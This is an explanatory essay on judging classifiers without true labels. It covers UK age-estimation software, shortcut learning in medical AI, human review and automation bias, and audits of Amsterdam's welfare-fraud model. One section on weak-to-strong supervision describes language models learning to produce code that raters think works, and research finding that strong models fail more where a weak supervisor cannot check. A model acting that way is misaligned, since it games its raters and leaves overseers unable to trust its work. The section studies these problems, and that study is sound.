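The Home Office can reply that its officers already make many mistakes without the software. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity that supports refugees, reports that border officials initially judged 1,885 people to be adults between July and December 2025. Of these, 949 later had a fuller assessment, which found 326 to be children, while 377 were still waiting for a result. Parliament's science office, POST, describes the 326 as 17% of those initially judged adults.

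The 17% is a minimum, because only 572 of the 949 people had received a result and the other 936 people had no second assessment. Of the 572, 326 (57%) were found to be children. If the assessments are right, between 17% and 87% of the 1,885 decisions were wrong. The real figure is probably well below 87%, because people with good evidence of being children are more likely to get a second assessment. Jha describes a similar pattern in a sample of 100 decisions from 2023–24 that the immigration inspector reviewed. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom officers had treated as adults, and found that 22 of them were children.

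These figures show that the present system needs improvement, but not whether the software would improve it, because they measure something different from NIST's tests. The 17% is a share of the people whom officers called adults, whereas Cognitec's two thirds is a share of 16-year-olds. Social workers make the later assessments by interviewing the person and considering her history, and they can be wrong too.

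A randomised trial like the one on bail in Dane County would be much more informative. Officers would see the software's estimate for half of the disputed arrivals, chosen at random, and would decide the rest without it. Social workers would then assess everybody, including the people judged to be adults, without knowing the software's estimates. Otherwise, their assessments might follow the estimates, and the software would appear more accurate than it was. The trial could show whether the estimates brought officers' decisions closer to those of social workers, who have more time and evidence, but it could not measure how often anyone was right about a person's real age.

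The Home Office has planned trials throughout 2026 and told Lighthouse that it has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review their reports independently. It has also hired the testing company Ingenium to test several kinds of biometric software over two years from September 2026, for £3 million. Biometric Update's *Ingenium begins two-year UK gov't contract for biometric testing and assurance* lists age assessment among them and says that Ingenium must report differences between groups, along with sample sizes and uncertainty.

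Human Rights Watch, the legal campaign group Foxglove and 61 other organisations have asked the Home Office to halt the plan before then, partly because they fear officers will come to defer to the software. Human Rights Watch says no other government appears to use the technology in this way. In October 2026, Foxglove accused the Home Secretary in *Email Shabana Mahmood* of refusing to publish the official impact assessments.

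The Home Office disbanded its scientific committee on age estimation shortly before it announced the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, told Lighthouse he suspected ministers wanted to avoid the committee's criticism. Two members said nobody had consulted them about the plan.

### Signals that people cannot see

Officers can look at a young person's face and form their own opinion, but some classifiers use signals that no person can perceive. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors knew of no visible difference. Patients' sex was on record, so anyone with the records could check the verdicts without seeing the signal.

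These records also let researchers test whether such accuracy carries over. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Edward Korot and colleagues trained a similar classifier on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It correctly classified 86.5% of new photographs from the same study, but only 78.6% of photographs from a specialist eye hospital. Among the hospital's photographs, it correctly classified 85.4% of healthy eyes and 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the small central area of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The researchers discovered this weakness only because the hospital had recorded each patient's sex; otherwise, they might have reported 86.5% and had no reason to doubt it.

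In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays alone, which radiologists cannot do. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Differences in body size and disease explained little of this result. The networks still predicted race after the researchers had filtered the images until people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

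William Lotter showed in 2024 that the technical settings used to take and process chest X-rays contribute to neural networks' predictions of a patient's race. Part of the signal may therefore come from how hospitals take the X-rays, and that part could change with a new machine. A network that can recover race from an X-ray may also use it when diagnosing disease, and a radiologist who reviews the same X-ray will not notice. A hospital can still detect unequal errors by comparing the program's diagnoses with biopsies or later illness in each racial group.

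### How a shortcut passes the test

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. An ordinary held-out test is poor at detecting shortcuts because its cases come from the same collection as the training data. If most cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass, most cows in the held-out photographs do too, so a program that has learned to recognise grass will score well on recognising cows.

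John Zech and colleagues showed this with pneumonia in 2018. They trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, and ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia.

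The network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those systems but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. To find out why, the researchers varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training systems. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the held-out X-rays. When one rate was ten times the other, its score on the held-out X-rays improved, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Someone who checked only the held-out X-rays would therefore have preferred the network with the stronger shortcut.

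A program that estimates age could have a similar fault. Suppose one program relies mainly on the shape of the jaw and another mainly on wear in the skin, and each is right for 95% of people with documents, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. The program that relies on skin may still overestimate the age of a boy who has spent months outdoors, sleeping badly. The agency could compare the programs on documented teenagers who work in the sun, for whom the two signals conflict, but nobody will think of that comparison without first suspecting the shortcut.

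Even programs with the same design can behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour and colleagues trained several networks to detect eye disease, changing only their random starting settings. The networks did about equally well on the usual test, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Training had not determined how they would treat unfamiliar images, so that depended on chance. As with the models of recovery after cardiac arrest, disagreement between equally good programs is a warning, but if they agree, it may mean only that they share a shortcut.

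### Training a model on work that nobody can grade

Companies that build language models face the same question when they train a model to do work their staff cannot evaluate. They commonly have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model until it produces answers that people rate highly. This works when the raters can recognise a good answer, but a rater who can grade a 20-line program may be unable to tell whether a 20,000-line one contains a security flaw. The company can hope that a model trained on short programs will also write good long ones.

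At least two rules fit the raters' verdicts on the short programs: writing code that works and writing code that raters think works. Wherever the raters are right, both rules earn equally high ratings, so we can't tell from those ratings which one the model has learned. The rules produce different code on the long programs, where nobody can grade the result. The second rule is a shortcut, like identifying a cow in a photograph by the grass around it.

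*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed a way to study this before such models existed. They used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. First they trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, making many mistakes. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

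PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

PGR is 14/20, or 70%, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model is right 74% of the time when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct answers. A PGR of 0% means that the strong model does no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 100% means that it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

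When the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. GPT-4 already had much of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and the labels mainly showed it which task to perform. They then changed the training objective to

(1 − α) × mismatch with the weak labels + α × mismatch with the strong model's own firm answers

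where α sets the balance between the two. This let the strong model keep an answer it was confident of when the weak label contradicted it, and raised the recovery to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, where ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about 10%. That task is closer to how companies actually train chatbots.

The researchers gave two reasons to doubt that their results would carry over to human supervisors. A strong model may imitate people's mistakes more easily than those of a small model, because it was trained on so much human writing. It may also have learned the tasks in the study from human text, but no human text shows how to do work beyond human ability.

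Later research supports the first worry. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes. Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels brought larger gains when the two were less alike, since the labels can then add knowledge the strong model lacks, and the strong model doesn't share all of the weaker model's errors. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as models become more capable. Experiments with an old, weak supervisor may therefore overstate how well a newer one would work.

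An average recovery rate can also hide where the remaining mistakes are. Wenkai Yang and colleagues tested this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2025) by giving strong models a second goal that conflicted with the one the weak model was teaching. Across their experiments, the strong models failed more often on cases the weak model did not understand than on cases it did, and the difference grew as the gap between the models widened. They call this deception, but they measured only where the failures occurred, not whether the models intended to deceive. Either way, a supervisor who judges a model by the behaviour she can check will think too well of the rest.

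Another approach uses no labels from a supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had a model search for a logically consistent set of labels in which it could predict each label from the others. On several tasks, including checking solutions to mathematics problems, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct answers. It also worked better than training on people's labels for guessing an author's gender from a text, which people do badly. But the method can only bring out ideas that are already salient to the model. It could not discover an arbitrary preference the researchers had invented for poems that mention the sun. Labels can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong, as when a program overestimates everyone's age by three years.

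*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that failed to carry over. Anthropic had copies of its Claude model look for better weak-to-strong training methods, using two small open models as supervisor and student. Human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap with existing methods, and the best method the Claude agents found recovered 97%. On new tasks, that method recovered 94% for mathematics but 47% for coding. When Anthropic used its ordinary training systems to apply the approach to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it found no statistically significant improvement.

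All of these researchers had the correct answers, which they needed to calculate the recovery rate and to notice when it fell. A company that used the same methods on work nobody can grade could not calculate the strong model's accuracy or the ceiling, so it would have to assume that the recovery rate from its experiments still applied. It can make that assumption more reasonable by testing on tasks that are slow or expensive, but not impossible, to grade. For example, it could train a model on weak labels for 20,000-line programs, then pay a team of engineers to spend several months examining a few of the results. If the recovery rate held steady as the programs grew from 20 lines to 2,000 and then to 20,000, that would be real evidence about somewhat longer programs, but weaker evidence about programs so complex that no team could find their flaws.

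## Can human reviewers and outside auditors supply the check?

When organisations cannot show how accurate a classifier is, they often promise that a person will check its verdicts. The Home Office, for example, says that an immigration officer will always decide a migrant's age, whatever the software estimates. But an officer can catch the software's mistakes only if she has some way of recognising them.

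### What Article 14 gives a reviewer

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and asylum cases. The requirement is in Article 14, whose current text appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Developers must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
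- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output in any particular case;
- stop it.

Knowledge of the system and power over it don't give a reviewer any more evidence about the person. A border official could know an age-estimation program's average error, guard against automation bias and have full authority to overrule the program, and still be unable to tell whether a girl is 16 or 19.

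Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as picking a suspect out of a crowd by his face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt the police and border authorities. These reviewers can check the match themselves by comparing the two photographs.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) discusses ways to test an organisation's compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer is able to overrule the program, but testing whether she does so at the right times requires an experiment using cases with known answers.

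### Whether people notice a program's mistakes

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the most thorough critique of such rules. Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that they all rely on people being able to oversee algorithms, which most research suggests people can't do. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes faulty algorithms look acceptable.

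Some of his evidence shows people trusting programs too much. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Other evidence shows people making poor decisions when they overrule programs. American judges often reject a risk score's recommendation to release somebody, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

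Green calls the judges' overrides detrimental, which is fair as a complaint about detention rates and racial inequality. But the overrides are weak evidence that the judges misjudged the risk, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. In the Dane County bail trial, the score alone would have done worse than the judge, so forcing the judge to follow it would have made decisions worse.

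Experiments give clearer evidence about deference, because researchers can plant mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms while showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 19.8% correctly, and the most experienced 45.5%.

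Training does not reliably solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The effect on the three cases with errors was probably larger, since the scores also include the three cases without them.

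In both experiments the doctors could have worked out the right answer from the evidence in front of them. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) studied a case closer to an uncheckable verdict, because there was no right answer. Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races, with advice from a simulated AI system. People who had no advice, or unbiased advice, chose candidates of each race equally often. When the system favoured one race, people chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. An employer could not have relied on these reviewers to remove racial bias from its software.

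Reviewers may also lose some of the skill that checking requires. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced it, the doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics may account for part of the fall.

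### How much a reviewer has to know

If a program classifies 80 of every 100 migrants correctly, and an official overrules ten of the 100 verdicts without knowing which are wrong, she will on average reverse eight correct verdicts and two wrong ones. The accuracy of the final decisions then falls from 80% to 74%. Accepting every verdict would keep accuracy at 80%, but her review would then serve no purpose.

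A reviewer who knows something can do better. If the program is right in a share a of cases, and she reverses a share h of its wrong verdicts and a share g of its right ones, the accuracy of the final decisions on a yes-or-no question is

a + h(1 − a) − ga

A reviewer improves accuracy only if h/g is greater than a/(1 − a), where h is her chance of reversing a wrong verdict, g is her chance of reversing a right one, and a is the program's accuracy. If the program is right 80% of the time, she must be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one, and if it is right 95% of the time, more than 19 times as likely. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the program was right 75% of the time, so the people judging used cars needed a ratio above three. Without explanations, their ratio was only about 1.3.

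A lender that cannot measure *a* does not know how good its reviewers would have to be. Its staff can still catch some errors without knowing who would have repaid, such as a missed payment that belongs to another customer. But if they have only the file that the program used, and the file is correct, they can either accept the program's forecast or guess.

Reviewers can add information that the program lacks. Green cites an encouraging example from Allegheny County, where a fault made the child maltreatment tool show staff miscalculated scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were more likely to disregard a score when it was miscalculated. The staff knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records. Still, the researchers could identify these mistakes by recalculating the scores, which is much easier than finding out whether a child was in danger.

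Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina found that human review depends heavily on the reviewer's ability to investigate a tool's results. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), they observed radiologists in three departments of an American hospital, who used opaque tools to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and estimate bone age. In all three departments, the tools often contradicted the radiologists' first opinions without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer consistently took the tool's results into account, questioning them and relating them to what they knew themselves. The others didn't do this, so the tools had little influence on their final judgements.

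Questioning a result takes time, and it helps most when the doctor can look again at a particular spot and decide whether it is a tumour or a blood vessel. A tool that gives only a child's bone age offers far less to question. For these reasons, it would be too simple to blame the other two departments for not trying.

An interview can also supply evidence that software working only from a face cannot. A social worker might ask a boy which class he was in when his sister was born, then ask his sister separately. But people easily overestimate what they learn from talking to somebody. In 2013, Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson reported that students predicted other students' grades less accurately after interviewing them than with only background facts such as earlier grades. Interviewers found the conversations informative even when the person interviewed was secretly answering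 at random. An agency should therefore test its interviews, like its software, on people whose ages it knows.

An officer's opinion is also a better check if she records it before she sees the program's estimate. A disagreement then shows that one of them is wrong and that the case deserves more attention. If she sees the estimate first, her agreement may mean only that she deferred to it.

### Who takes the blame

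When a reviewer approves a bad verdict, people may blame her for missing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system may absorb the blame in a similar way, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

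In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that she was looking away from the road. Whether or not it was fair to charge only her, she might have seen Herzberg if she had been watching. By contrast, an official who approves a program's estimate of a girl's age could miss a mistake even while paying full attention.

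Green worries that oversight rules encourage this transfer of blame. The company behind COMPAS wrote that staff should use their professional judgement and override the score where appropriate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion when it allowed the use of the score in Loomis's case. The company can therefore say the judge made the decision, and the judge can say an official assessment supported it, without either having to show that the score was right.

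Under his alternative, before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify the algorithm in writing, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, as critics of automation want, but somebody then has to examine the evidence.

### What auditors can establish

An audit is an examination by somebody who did not build or choose the system. What auditors can find out depends on their access:

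| What they examine | Access they need | What they can establish | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Design records, staff instructions, test reports | Who approved the system, what tests they ran and whether they followed their own rules | Whether the reports are accurate |
| Outputs | Verdicts on real people and the groups they belong to, or a way to submit invented cases | How often the system selects each group, and whether irrelevant changes affect its verdicts | Why it gives those verdicts |
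| The model itself | Code, parameters and preferably training data | Which facts it uses and how, and whether others can reproduce its results | Whether the rule it learned holds for people outside the data |

None of these kinds of access provides the missing true answers. An auditor needs labels to report error rates, and usually has to accept the organisation's own.

Audits can still find many faults. In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against a standard set of requirements and found that six did not meet them. That is a good reason to question those six, but meeting the requirements does not show that the other three are usually right.

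### Amsterdam's Smart Check

One of the most informative audits examined Smart Check, a model that the city of Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city wanted the model to be fair. Caseworkers were making that choice at the time, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. An investigation can be distressing, since officials may demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

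The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. It was an explainable boosting machine, which is designed to let people see how each fact affects the score. Applicants who scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator. The city left out gender, nationality and age. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warned that using such sensitive information often makes models biased.

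The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies several problems with them. The city admitted that its staff had to interpret what made an application "investigation-worthy". Over half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The model also learned only from people someone had already chosen to investigate. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the model could learn the same bias.

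The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. These are the results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
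| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but the last suggests that it treated Dutch applicants worse. The measures are connected because the share of applicants wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. For non-Dutch applicants, that is 53.0% × 33.3%, or 17.7%. If the city wrongly flagged the same share of both groups but still flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, its flags would have to be wrong more often for Dutch applicants.

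Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were biased too, but in a different direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In a standard version of this method, the weight of a case is

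(share of cases in its group × share of cases with its label) / share of cases with both

Suppose there are 1,000 past cases. Of the 600 people with Western nationalities, 300 have the label "investigation-worthy", as do 300 of the 400 with non-Western nationalities. A Western case with the label gets a weight of 1.2, which is the share of all cases that are Western (0.6) times the share that have the label (0.6), divided by the share that are both (0.3). By the same formula, non-Western cases with the label get 0.8, Western cases without it get 0.8, and non-Western cases without it get 1.6. After weighting, 60% of each group counts as investigation-worthy.

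Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions, and the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But reweighting treats a difference in labels the same way whether prejudice caused it or one group really did make more mistakes, and it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Lighthouse Reports also found that the correction widened the gap between parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked.

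### What the pilot showed

The city's advisers, including the consultancy Deloitte, approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city dropped some variables in response. In March 2022 the Participation Council still asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

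In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than before, although the city had wanted fewer investigations, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

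The threshold was probably too low, since cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed that easily. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate would mean about 98 women, and a difference of 18 people could easily be chance. If it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the gap would still be 22%, but chance would be an unlikely explanation.

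Accounts of the pilot differ on how well anyone could have counted such mistakes. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes an employee who checked each flagged application before a full investigation. If staff knew which applications the model had flagged, automation bias could have made its flags look more accurate than they were, even though the city had trained staff to resist it.

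In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to using its caseworkers, although it had found in its own tests that they were biased too.

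Amsterdam's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account. It reports positive results on the chosen measures and attributes the decision to the city council's concerns. The journalists' account is better supported because they published the figures, which the city had calculated for them. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, still claims that the model assesses applications better than staff do and leads to fewer needless investigations, and an auditor who read only the documents could have believed this.

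The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model, but privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records. So the journalists wrote tests for the city to run on the real data, and received only totals for each group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, this may be the first arrangement of its kind. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Other public bodies could copy the arrangement, but outsiders would still have to rely on the organisation's labels, despite their faults.

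### Error rates and selection rates

Those faults can make an unfair model look fair. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom have made serious mistakes. Prejudiced investigators label 200 people in the first group as worth investigating, including 100 who made no serious mistakes. In the second group, they label only the 100 who made serious mistakes. If a model copies these labels perfectly, an auditor who tests it against them will find no errors in either group. But the model wrongly flags 100 of the 900 people in the first group who made no serious mistakes, or 11%, and nobody in the second.

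An auditor who compares selection rates, the share of each group that the model flags, will find that they are 20% and 10%. She needs only the verdicts and a record of who belongs to which group to calculate them. In Amsterdam, likewise, the finding that the original model flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.6% of Dutch ones did not depend on the investigators' judgement, but the other three measures did. If the investigators had wrongly confirmed 100 of the model's flags for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged would have been 27.7%, not 17.7%.

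*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes how such errors can build up. If officials check one group more often, they find more violations in it, which gives a distorted picture of the group. A model trained on those findings may then send officials back to the same group.

Comparing error rates is a sound method when the labels are reliable. In a 2022 interim judgment, the Institute said that software for supervising online exams could discriminate indirectly if it detected darker faces less well. Anyone can confirm that a student was sitting in front of the camera, so the error rates would show how often the software failed for each group.

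Selection rates don't show whether a model's flags are correct. A model may flag one group more often because that group makes more mistakes on its applications, perhaps because the forms are available only in Dutch. A lottery that flagged 10% of each group would pass the test, even though its flags would have no relation to who had made a mistake. An auditor also finds gaps only between the groups she compares, so a model that flags men and women at the same rate overall might still flag far too many migrant women.

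A gap between groups can still oblige an organisation to defend itself. Under the Dutch law that Weerts describes, a seemingly neutral practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group is illegal unless it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. She stresses that no statistic can replace a court's judgement on these points. But an agency will struggle to show that its program is suitable for finding fraud if it has never been able to measure whether the program finds any.

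This happened to DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive more money, and DUO used a risk profile to choose whose address to check. Weerts notes that students with a non-European migration background were overrepresented in these checks. In November 2024, the Dutch government announced it would repay more than 10,000 students whom DUO had penalised, without trying to establish which of them had been living with their parents.
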